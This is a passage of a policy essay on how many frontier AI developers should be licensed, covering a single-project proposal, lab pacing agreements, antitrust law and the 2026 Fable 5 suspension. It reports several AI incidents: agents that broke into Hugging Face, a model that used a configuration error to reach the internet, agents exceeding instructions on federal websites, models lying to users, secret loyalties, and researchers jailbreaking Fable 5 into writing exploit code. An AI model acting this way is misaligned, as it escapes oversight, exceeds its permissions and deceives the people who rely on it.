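Whether slower progress would be a disadvantage depends on whether someone cares more about the US beating China or about having more time for safety research. A single project would also be easier to stop deliberately, because fewer people would have to agree. For example, if its researchers saw early signs that a model was deceiving them, they could investigate before going further. In the LessWrong discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project*, several readers thought this a serious argument for centralization. One of them added that a government closely supervising several developers might be able to pause them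 all just as easily.

A participant in the same discussion thought the case for merging the American and Chinese projects was stronger than for merging the American ones, because the US government can regulate racing between its own companies but not racing with China. MAGIC would end the US-China race if both countries joined and neither cheated. Intelsat for AGI would invite China only as a later member, on the assumption that the US would not accept it as a founder, and Forethought acknowledges that a project without China could lead to racing or conflict. Readers of Hadshar and Davidson's paper doubted that the two governments would agree to work together, and one expected each to run a secret project using whatever its scientists learned in the shared one.

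### Power without a rival

Hadshar and Davidson object to centralization mainly because it would concentrate power. A sole project would have more resources than any of several competitors. Fewer outsiders would have both the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. The project would also be closer to the government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

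If there were only one developer, everyone else would have less access to advanced AI. Competing developers have to sell good models cheaply or lose customers to someone who does. A monopolist could sell older models at a high price and keep the best for itself, which would increase its advantage over everyone who depended on the older ones.

At worst, a small group could use the project to take permanent control of a country. One way to do this would be through secret loyalties, where developers train a model to serve particular people without anyone else knowing. Rival laboratories with similar expertise might discover this if they examined the model. But Hadshar and Davidson note that competition can also make secret loyalties harder to prevent, because a chief executive in a fierce race has a ready excuse for skipping the necessary checks.

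A government could by law require a sole project to disclose its capabilities and risk assessments, and forbid it to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in media companies. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would help, but would be easier to abandon than competition. A company loses money if it ignores its competitors, but a charter restrains a project only if somebody enforces it. They had seen no plan that would reliably restrain a project once it became extremely powerful.

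Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, argues that most people behave reasonably well partly because they depend on others who have about as much power as they do. The leaders of a sole project would depend on others much less, so even well-meaning leaders might become worse. He allows that a single project may still be the best available option, because agreeing on safety standards is harder with many developers.

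How much weight this deserves depends on the other risks. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from AI systems that pursue the wrong goals below 10%, and they mention that many people put it higher. One reader objected that if nobody can control the first very powerful system, it matters little who was meant to control it. Hadshar and Davidson replied that a higher estimate would not settle the question, because centralization could increase that risk by intensifying the race with China.

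Another critic argued that any regulation strict enough to prevent racing would amount to centralization, because one body would decide who could train what, when and by which methods. One of the authors disagreed, using "centralization" only for cases where a single project does all the pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. A regulator that can refuse a training run doesn't own the resulting model. The distinction matters for a licensing regime with several licensees, which would centralize permission but leave the technology with several developers. Hadshar and Davidson include among the better possible arrangements one in which multiple projects need a central body's approval for significantly more capable models.

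### Theft of model weights

A thief has fewer targets if there is only one developer, and a government would probably guard that developer closely. With several developers, a thief who wanted any frontier model could attack the one with the weakest defenses. One reader illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose an attack on a sole project has a 50% chance of success. If an attacker dividing its effort between three projects has a 33% chance against each, the chance that at least one theft succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. The chance against each project would have to fall to about 21% for three projects to be as safe as one.

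That calculation assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently. It also leaves out some disadvantages of having a single target. A national project could convince China that AGI was decisive and that the US meant to dominate it, so Chinese spies might attack earlier and with more resources. The project could also be bigger than the companies it replaced. In Hadshar's example, the government replaces three laboratories of 100 employees each with a project of 1,000, so more than three times as many people could leak something.

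Hadshar and Davidson expect centralization to do more to stop criminals and smaller states from stealing dangerous models than to stop China, which is highly capable and would have the most reason to keep trying.

Arguably, security should be judged against the level the danger requires, since three adequately protected developers may be acceptable even if one would be safer. One reply from the paper's side estimated that the US government could provide very strong security to between two and five projects. This was a guess, but it is one of the few suggestions in the debate that bear directly on the size of a cap. If correct, it would be a reason not to license a dozen developers, but only a weak reason to license just one.

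### Competing to be safer

Hadshar and Davidson also argue that rivalry can improve safety through what they call a race to the top. Competitors examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible. Companies also have a reason to make safer products if customers want them and can recognize them.

On LessWrong, a critic answered that more projects mean more chances to build a disastrous system, the argument from independent accidents in the previous section. A co-author replied that they also mean more chances to find a solution. A single careful company might prove that ordinary training methods produce dangerous goals, or show that a safe method is also profitable, and the others would then have no excuse for ignoring the result. The co-author would rather have five projects, two of which had solved the problem, than one project with a two-in-five chance of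 having solved it.

This is plausible only if the solution spreads faster than the danger. The critic doubted that it would, because companies would have to share valuable secrets with competitors. The critic had seen no race to the top in the previous year and called the companies' published safety policies weak. Customers might not reward a safer model, since very few people could verify that it was safe. The author answered that customers could rely on a regulator or a government institute to judge safety. If so, a licensing authority that published its assessments would make a race to the top more likely.

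The two returned to the question later, after companies had released models that blatantly lied to users. Many people, including the critic, used the models anyway because they were so capable. The critic became somewhat more pessimistic about pressure from customers. The other participant agreed and had also become more worried about racing, but still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

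These numbers fit the arguments, though nobody derived them from a model. A second developer ends the monopoly and can check the first, while a sixth adds less competition and less of a check on the others, and is one more place where an accident or theft can happen. The estimate covers only Western projects, so a treaty that also licensed Chinese developers would license more in total.

### One trainer and many sellers

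In the same discussion, a participant proposed dividing the work between a single project and more than five private companies. The project would do all the pre-training and test the resulting models for catastrophic dangers, and could do nothing else. The companies would adapt the models for particular purposes, check that each use was safe and compete to sell them. In terms of Smith's stages, there would be one license to train frontier models and many to deploy them.

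This arrangement would prevent racing in the most expensive stage of training, at least within the West. The project could not charge customers monopoly prices or use its profits for political lobbying. The participant who proposed it said someone would still have to work out whether these limits would hold.

There are two reasons to doubt that they would. First, the project would be allowed to turn its models into AI researchers for its own use. If these greatly sped up AI research, the most important use of the technology would happen inside the project before any company received a model. Second, the companies would depend on the project for every new model. A comment on *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* makes the general point that whoever controls development can cut off everyone else's access. Cotton-Barratt considered a similar arrangement and worried that it kept a single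 point of control, so much would depend on who decided which companies received models and on what terms.

Sellers would still provide some check on the project. They would employ people who understood the models and might notice hidden loyalties, and they would have a strong commercial interest in complaining if the project kept its best work to itself. But to act on a complaint, they would probably need complete copies of the project's models, so that they could keep running the ones they already had. Handing over those copies would bring back some of the risk of theft.

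Hadshar and Davidson suggest a comparable rule for a market with several developers. The leader would have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used to train its best model. This would stop the leader from getting too far ahead and leave the others able to train their own models.

### One company and many owners

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes spreading ownership instead. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people, pension funds and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. The host government would promise not to nationalize the companies or impose punitive taxes on them. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. If there were only one, he notes, the US could require a license for AGI projects and grant it only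 to that company, which would amount to a cap of one.

He favors ordinary companies over a new international body mainly because they already exist. Company law has a long record, investors understand it, and nobody would have to negotiate a treaty first. He thinks wide ownership would also make the project harder to seize, because rich and influential people in many countries would lose money if a government took it over. Rival states could profit from the leading project as shareholders, so they would have slightly less reason to race against it, but he does not expect this to persuade China to give up its own projects.

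Open ownership would be unequal, but Bostrom argues that a nationalized American project would be more unequal. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same share and approaches 1 when one person has everything. He estimates that worldwide stock ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. A project that belonged equally to all Americans and nobody else would have a coefficient of 0.96, because it would exclude about 96% of the world's population.

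These figures measure who owns the company, and control can be far more concentrated. In Bostrom's illustrative example, class A shares have one vote each, class B shares have ten and class C shares have a thousand. Anyone could buy class A, while the founders and other key parties might receive class C. If class C made up 1% of the shares and class A the other 99%, class C holders would have 91% of the votes.

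Even with one vote per share, most people would leave the voting to fund managers. Bostrom cites research showing that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies. He compares this delegation to citizens electing representatives. The comparison is only partly convincing, because people choose a fund for its cost and returns, and few know how it votes.

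Bostrom also thinks that keeping the company separate from the government would let each check the other. The government could block a dangerous product, and the company could resist being used as a tool of the state. He points out that if there were several companies, each would have less power to withhold a product, because another might sell it. He sees this as a reason to have only one company, or very few, if developers are to have much influence over how people use AGI.

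Investors unsure which company would win could buy shares in all of them, and would then lose little when one overtook another. Shared ownership might therefore reduce what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, and with it the pressure to cut corners. But companies with the same owners may also be less eager to expose each other's failures.

### What could take a rival's place

A rival developer can understand what the leader is doing, offer customers an alternative and continue to develop AI if the leader has to stop. Voters and shareholders usually can't do these things. A monopoly would have to provide for all three in some other way. Without a backup, governments and customers would have nothing to turn to if the sole developer failed.

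Inspectors from other countries could provide much of the understanding if they worked inside the project and could report to their own governments. Competing sellers could keep prices down as long as they received new models. The ability to continue after the project stops is harder to replace. Bostrom suggests giving each of several countries a cryptographic key and designing the data centers to run only while enough of those countries approve. No country could stop the project alone, but a large enough group could. Shutting down a project that has turned dangerous is valuable, but afterward only those who had already copied the models would have a working frontier system.

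Intelsat for AGI might go further, perhaps unintentionally. Six of the nine founders could decrypt the weights, with or without the US, and half of the computing power would be on other founders' territory. If the US broke the agreement, six other governments could in principle decrypt the latest model and run it themselves. They would also need engineers who knew the system, so the project would have to employ some outside the US from the beginning. The partners would then be close to having a rival developer in reserve.

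A second American licensee could expose misconduct by the first, but it would help much less against a president who wanted to misuse both. Foreign governments with keys and data centers could do more in that situation, and so could a licensee in a country that the US doesn't control. Foreign governments would be less useful against abuses by a company's own managers, which a domestic competitor might notice sooner.

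## The attempt by rival labs to slow down together in 2026

Developers can stop racing without merging if they agree to slow down, an approach supporters call pacing. In 2026 the heads of four American developers endorsed it, and two of the companies delayed some of their work. By early December, however, the four companies had not announced any binding agreement with each other.

### From the staff petition to the November statements

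On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a mechanism that could pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic as saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

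In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. It argued that competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. Axios compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, because AI might be safer if every company slowed down, but a company that did so by itself would fall behind.

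In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a plan for getting out of this dilemma (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for acting now: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a more capable group of misaligned systems might do. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time, but that an extra year or two would now be much more useful.

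In the first of his three steps, each company would give independent evaluators about as much access as employees have. Anthropic committed to this alone. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the plan. The United States and China, the two governments that mattered most, did not support it. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

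On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and none of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI.

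Anthropic and OpenAI both returned to the subject on 30 November. The first announcement that morning was Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit both the use of AI to improve AI and the overall pace of development.

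A few hours later OpenAI published "People must remain in control of the future", by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* confirms the date. OpenAI wrote that it wanted a market "in which many companies can succeed", not a race with a single winner. It proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved.

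### What the companies did alone and what they asked of rivals

The table's sources are OpenAI's statement, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

| Company | Did or promised alone | Asked of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Admitted evaluators; moved pretraining of its next model from November to January; began waiting 14 days before a new model may help to build later ones | Mandatory evaluators and testing; a wait of 60 to 90 days; no passing of capability thresholds without matching safety improvements |
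| OpenAI | Promised to admit evaluators; paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September; published a measure of its progress | Shared limits on superintelligence; proof of adequate safeguards before each capability threshold |

Anthropic wants all developers to wait four to six times as long as it waits now. The difference roughly indicates how cautious a company thinks it can be while its rivals are unrestricted. Amodei called even a six-week delay substantial, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seemed less worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although other news may have moved the price.

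OpenAI said its September pause had "a real competitive cost" and complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing what standards other companies followed. It published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict the next piece of text, to make comparison easier. The idea came partly from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called for shared measures of progress in an essay on 22 November, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

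Perplexity alone would be a poor basis for an agreement. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki concedes that labs' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated the scores with its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The company also left open who would enforce the limits.

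A company could take or reverse any step in the middle column without anyone else's consent. To go further, the companies would have to rely on each other's promises, and then their number would matter.

### Why small groups keep agreements more easily

Companies that have agreed to slow down can watch each other and respond, a situation that economists study as a repeated game.

Suppose n equal firms slow down together and split a total gain of 1 each quarter, for example because they no longer have to outspend each other. Each receives 1/n. A firm that secretly breaks the agreement takes the whole gain for T quarters, until the others catch it. The firms then go back to racing, and none of them gains anything more. Firms care less about later gains, valuing a gain one quarter from now at δ times the same gain today, where δ is between 0 and 1.

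A firm that always complies receives, in today's value,

(1/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (1/n) / (1 − δ)

A cheat receives

1 + δ + … + δᵀ⁻¹ = (1 − δᵀ) / (1 − δ)

Compliance pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 1/n ≥ 1 − δᵀ, or

δᵀ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The right-hand side gets closer to 1 as n grows, so cheating has to be detected sooner for the agreement to hold. Cheating can at most double a firm's share in a group of two, but can multiply it by ten in a group of ten. The table shows how many full quarters cheating can go undetected before a firm does better by cheating than by complying.

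| Firms | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

The second column describes firms that care less about the future. A firm might care less if it expects the race to end within a year or two, or if it thinks the agreement will soon collapse whatever the firm does.

Detecting cheating faster can make up for having more developers in an agreement. Two American companies could probably keep an agreement with annual inspections. If δ is 0.9, the thirteen or more companies in or close behind the leading group in late 2026 would need to discover cheating within about ten weeks to keep one. If inspectors always caught cheating within a month, up to 28 firms could have reason to comply. Treaty negotiators could therefore spend more on verification instead of admitting fewer developers.

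It is unclear whether anyone can detect cheating that fast. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. So outsiders can measure a developer's pace at least roughly if the developer cooperates.

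The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. If he is right, an agreement that relied on the companies' own reports could keep very few members.

### A lead that rivals cannot take back

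The formula assumes that a cheat loses everything when the others find out, but an AI developer might not. A company that spent six months secretly training a better model would still have the model, and six months is usually longer than the gap between American developers. If the model could also speed up the company's research, its lead might keep growing after the others started racing again.

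The formula can include this. Suppose that after its discovery the cheat keeps a fraction k of the total gain every quarter. Compliance then pays only if

(1 − k)δᵀ ≥ 1 − 1/n

If a cheat keeps a share k of the gain that is greater than 1/n, where n is the number of firms, it does better than a loyal member even if the others catch it at once, so no inspection is fast enough. With ten firms, the cheat needs to keep only a little over a tenth of the gain, while with two it needs more than half. Small groups are therefore more robust to this problem too, but even two firms can't sustain an agreement if a short burst of cheating could win the race.

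The assumption that firms are equal also makes agreements look easier than they are. A weak developer that receives 5% of the shared gain has a stronger reason to cheat than one that receives half. By the same arithmetic, with δ at 0.9, the others would have to catch it within about six weeks. But a weak developer probably couldn't take the whole gain by cheating, as the model assumes it could, because it would first have to overtake everyone else.

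Competition from developers outside the agreement could also end it. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. If only American companies slowed down, they might abandon the agreement when a Chinese company came close to catching up, even if they had all kept their promises to each other until then.

A licensing regime could deal with cheating better than a voluntary agreement can. When rivals punish a lab that cheats by racing again, they also harm themselves, so they may prefer to forgive it. A licensing authority could revoke the lab's license, order cloud companies to stop serving it, and require it to delete the model it had trained, while the other labs kept going slowly. These penalties don't get weaker as the number of licensees grows, although a government might be reluctant to impose them on its own leading company.

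### The cartel objection

The same formula describes price-fixing. Here the shared gain is the extra profit that n companies earn by keeping prices high. A company that secretly undercuts the others takes their customers until the others notice, and then prices fall for everyone. Price-fixing is therefore also easier to sustain when there are few companies and each quickly finds out what the others are doing.

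The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* warns that openness can help a cartel, using American railways as its example. Railways that wanted to keep prices high lobbied for a rule requiring every company to publish its rates, which made secret discounts impossible. The article argues that evaluators would help an AI cartel in the same way by opening companies' records. It also suggests a financial motive, since slowing down together would let companies cut their enormous spending on training without fear that a competitor would overtake them.

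*Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), from the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, makes a different complaint, about companies outside the agreement. A firm that has already accepted a costly rule gains an advantage if the state imposes it on rivals that haven't, which economists call raising rivals' costs. *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (Il Foglio, 2026), published the day before, had conceded that Anthropic's first step was credible because it was expensive and bound only Anthropic. The other two steps would bind its competitors.

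In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that the company proposing the slowdown was ahead in the race and preparing to go public. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic is not only seeking protection. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have obeyed the new law. Anthropic's draft bill would also exempt small competitors. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind it covers only companies with very large models and either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

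Still, an honest safety agreement could do the same economic damage as a dishonest one. If every developer holds back its next model, customers wait longer for better models and the current ones keep their value. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much danger the delay removes. Il Foglio doubts that it removes much, and would rather require secure test environments, rapid incident reports and full liability for negligent releases. Those measures seem worth having in any case, but they wouldn't help with a model that its developer doesn't know how to control.

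### How antitrust law treats a joint pause

The Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering any justification.

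A joint pause is formally an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might well treat it as a limit on output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a safety justification would probably not save an agreement treated this way. The guide adds that the wording would matter, and that companies that agreed to invest jointly in safety research, while each set its own timetable, would be in a much better position than companies that agreed to slow down.

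Safety arguments have failed even under the more lenient test. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by telling the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this, because Congress had decided in favor of competition and an industry could not argue that competition itself was the danger. Felstead, a lawyer who studies AI policy, thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since most of the people at risk from a catastrophe are not customers of the companies involved. But a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation and triple damages, as well as lawsuits by state governments that a friendly federal administration couldn't prevent.

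The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. Felstead considers three versions. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If all of them sign a contract to pause, the risk is high. In the intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses. This is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

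Firm commitments, inspections and penalties would make a pause effective, but they would also help a prosecutor because they tend to prove that the companies had an agreement. Under current law, the kind of pause that carries the least legal risk for American developers is therefore also the least likely to last.

### Supervision, narrower cooperation and exemptions

The simplest solution is for a government to order the pause. A company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors, so Felstead thinks the antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress required developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, though he thinks Congress is unlikely to do this soon. A licensing treaty could have the same effect if each state wrote the pace of development into its domestic licensing law. Licensees would then report to the authority and would not need to discuss their plans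 with each other.

Companies could also limit what they coordinate. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists other kinds of cooperation, including joint tests, reports of near-misses and shared computing power for safety work. American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that companies could share technical information about cyberattacks, as long as they didn't share prices or business plans. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that this precedent doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

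Pacing is a particularly difficult case because of the information it requires. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, suggested in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that exchanges of old, aggregated information with no strategic value be presumed lawful. But enforcing a pause requires someone to know what each company is doing now. An inspector could hold that information without passing it to competitors, provided the companies trusted the inspector to tell them if anyone cheated.

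Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, agreed that legitimate safety work needs no exemption. These statements, which Mondaq collected, should reassure companies that want to share tests and security warnings, but they offer much less reassurance to a company that wants to promise a rival it will delay its next model.

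Formal guidance would help, but the antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 and had not issued one when AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* described the gap. In July, Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill for a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Amodei had asked for competitors to be allowed to discuss joint limits on pace (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*), which an exemption for threat information would not cover.

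### Whether a cap would make a cartel more likely

If nothing else differs, the formula gives the same result for a regime that caps licensees at three and a regime with no cap whose criteria only three developers meet. With δ at 0.9, a price-fixing agreement could survive three quarters of undetected cheating.

If the three raise their prices, the extra profit attracts new competitors, which can apply for licenses when there is no cap. If there is a 10% chance each quarter that a competitor arrives and ends the extra profit, the three value the next quarter's profit at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of this quarter's, and their agreement can tolerate only one quarter of cheating. Under a cap, no competitor can arrive, so the extra profit lasts as long as the three stick together. A cap therefore makes a cartel more likely than open criteria do, even with the same number of firms.

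New competitors would also threaten a voluntary agreement to slow down, because they might refuse to join. They would be much less of a threat if the licensing authority set the pace, since they would have to accept it to get a license. If the licensing criteria were also open, competition could lower prices without speeding up development.

This advantage depends on newcomers being able to meet the criteria, and existing licensees would have reason to lobby for stricter ones. The public might notice a refusal to raise a cap from three to four more easily than it could tell whether a technical requirement served safety or kept out rivals. In late 2026, though, about a dozen companies were close behind the leaders, and some could probably qualify under reasonable criteria. A cap of three would exclude them however safe they were.

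If states wanted a cap for other reasons, they could reduce the danger of a cartel by issuing fixed-term licenses and letting outsiders compete for them when they expired. They could also have a competition authority monitor prices and forbid licensees to exchange commercial plans. But a developer might not spend billions on training if it could lose its license in a few years, so the term would have to be fairly long. Until it ended, customers would depend on the competition authority to notice collusion.

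## Losing one licensee: the Fable 5 suspension and the fall of Arthur Andersen

A licensee can stop operating because of a government order, an accident or the loss of its license. If only a few developers hold licenses, customers of the one that stops have few alternatives, and a regulator may hesitate to punish any licensee. Several interruptions at the frontier in 2026 give some idea of how often this might happen and whether it would affect several licensees at once.

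### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality.

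Legally, the order was a license requirement. The Commerce Department imposed it through an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, confidentially and without public consultation, that it now needs a license to export something. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), this was the first time it had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law allows this, because someone who types a question and receives an answer never obtains the model itself. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

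The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could write the same code, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5.

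On 26 June the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. Because he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to do so (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), the company in practice had something close to a conditional license.

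### What users could switch to

Most Fable 5 users had reasonable alternatives. Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, remained available, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Chinese company Moonshot released an open-weight coding model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on the day of the order. Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* recommended it along with another open-weight model, MiniMax M3, which quickly became one of the most popular models among Kilo's users. But Kilo sells access to these models, and their popularity doesn't show that they were as good as Fable 5.

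The partners who had used Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own software had a bigger problem, because they probably had no full replacement. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at this than any other model. Having many developers doesn't guarantee a substitute for the best model at a particular task.

A low cap might also have removed some of the alternatives. If Anthropic and OpenAI had been the only two licensees, users could have switched to GPT-5.5, but Moonshot and MiniMax could have offered only models below the licensing threshold. Users who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever happens to the developer, which helps during an interruption but also means that nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

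Even a single licensee could provide some backup if the government suspended only its newest model. Customers would go back to the previous one, as many of Anthropic's did. That would not help if the government closed the whole company, or if the older model had the same flaw.

### Restrictions on OpenAI at the same time

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government asked for the limited launch and that OpenAI told officials who the partners were. The government approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, after getting permission, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

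So for about five days, the public could not use the newest model from either company. The two restrictions were related, since the same administration was worried about what new models could do in cyberattacks and had set up its voluntary pre-release reviews on 2 June. But OpenAI accepted a request to delay a launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people were already using. Rozenshtein also reports that the government had no plans to put similar export controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

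Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House AI adviser, called the result a licensing regime whose requirements nobody knew, including the officials running it. It predicted that the government would refuse every public release until it had a safety standard. This was too pessimistic, since both models were on general release within two weeks. But without published requirements, it was hard for any developer to know whether it would be next.

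In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it thinks no company can currently make a model that resists every attempt to get around its safeguards. It argued that if one narrow failure were enough to withdraw a model, the government would have to stop every new frontier release. A licensing authority could make the same mistake by setting a condition that no developer could meet. All its licensees would then fail at the same time, however many there were.

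Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over these models a "kill switch". For them, another licensee would have been a backup only if it was outside the United States and didn't depend on American chips or data centers that Washington could also cut off.

### Pauses in training

OpenAI also interrupted its own work twice. In the summer it stopped reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the company's first pause for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack capabilities.

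The second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) links the pause to a different problem, which OpenAI had disclosed hours before announcing the pause. During the summer, its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites, and in one case they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere.

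Together the two pauses lasted about 25 days, or 7% of the year. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, or about 5%. Unlike the suspension, a pause in training or a postponed pretraining run like Anthropic's leaves existing models in service and only delays the next one. Customers may hardly notice a delay of a few weeks if another licensee releases a model in the meantime.

OpenAI's problems mostly seem to have been specific to OpenAI, which suggests that a second developer could have carried on. But while fixing them, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their test environments, and the agents discovered previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool found in many web systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Any other developer running the same version would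 have had the same vulnerability.

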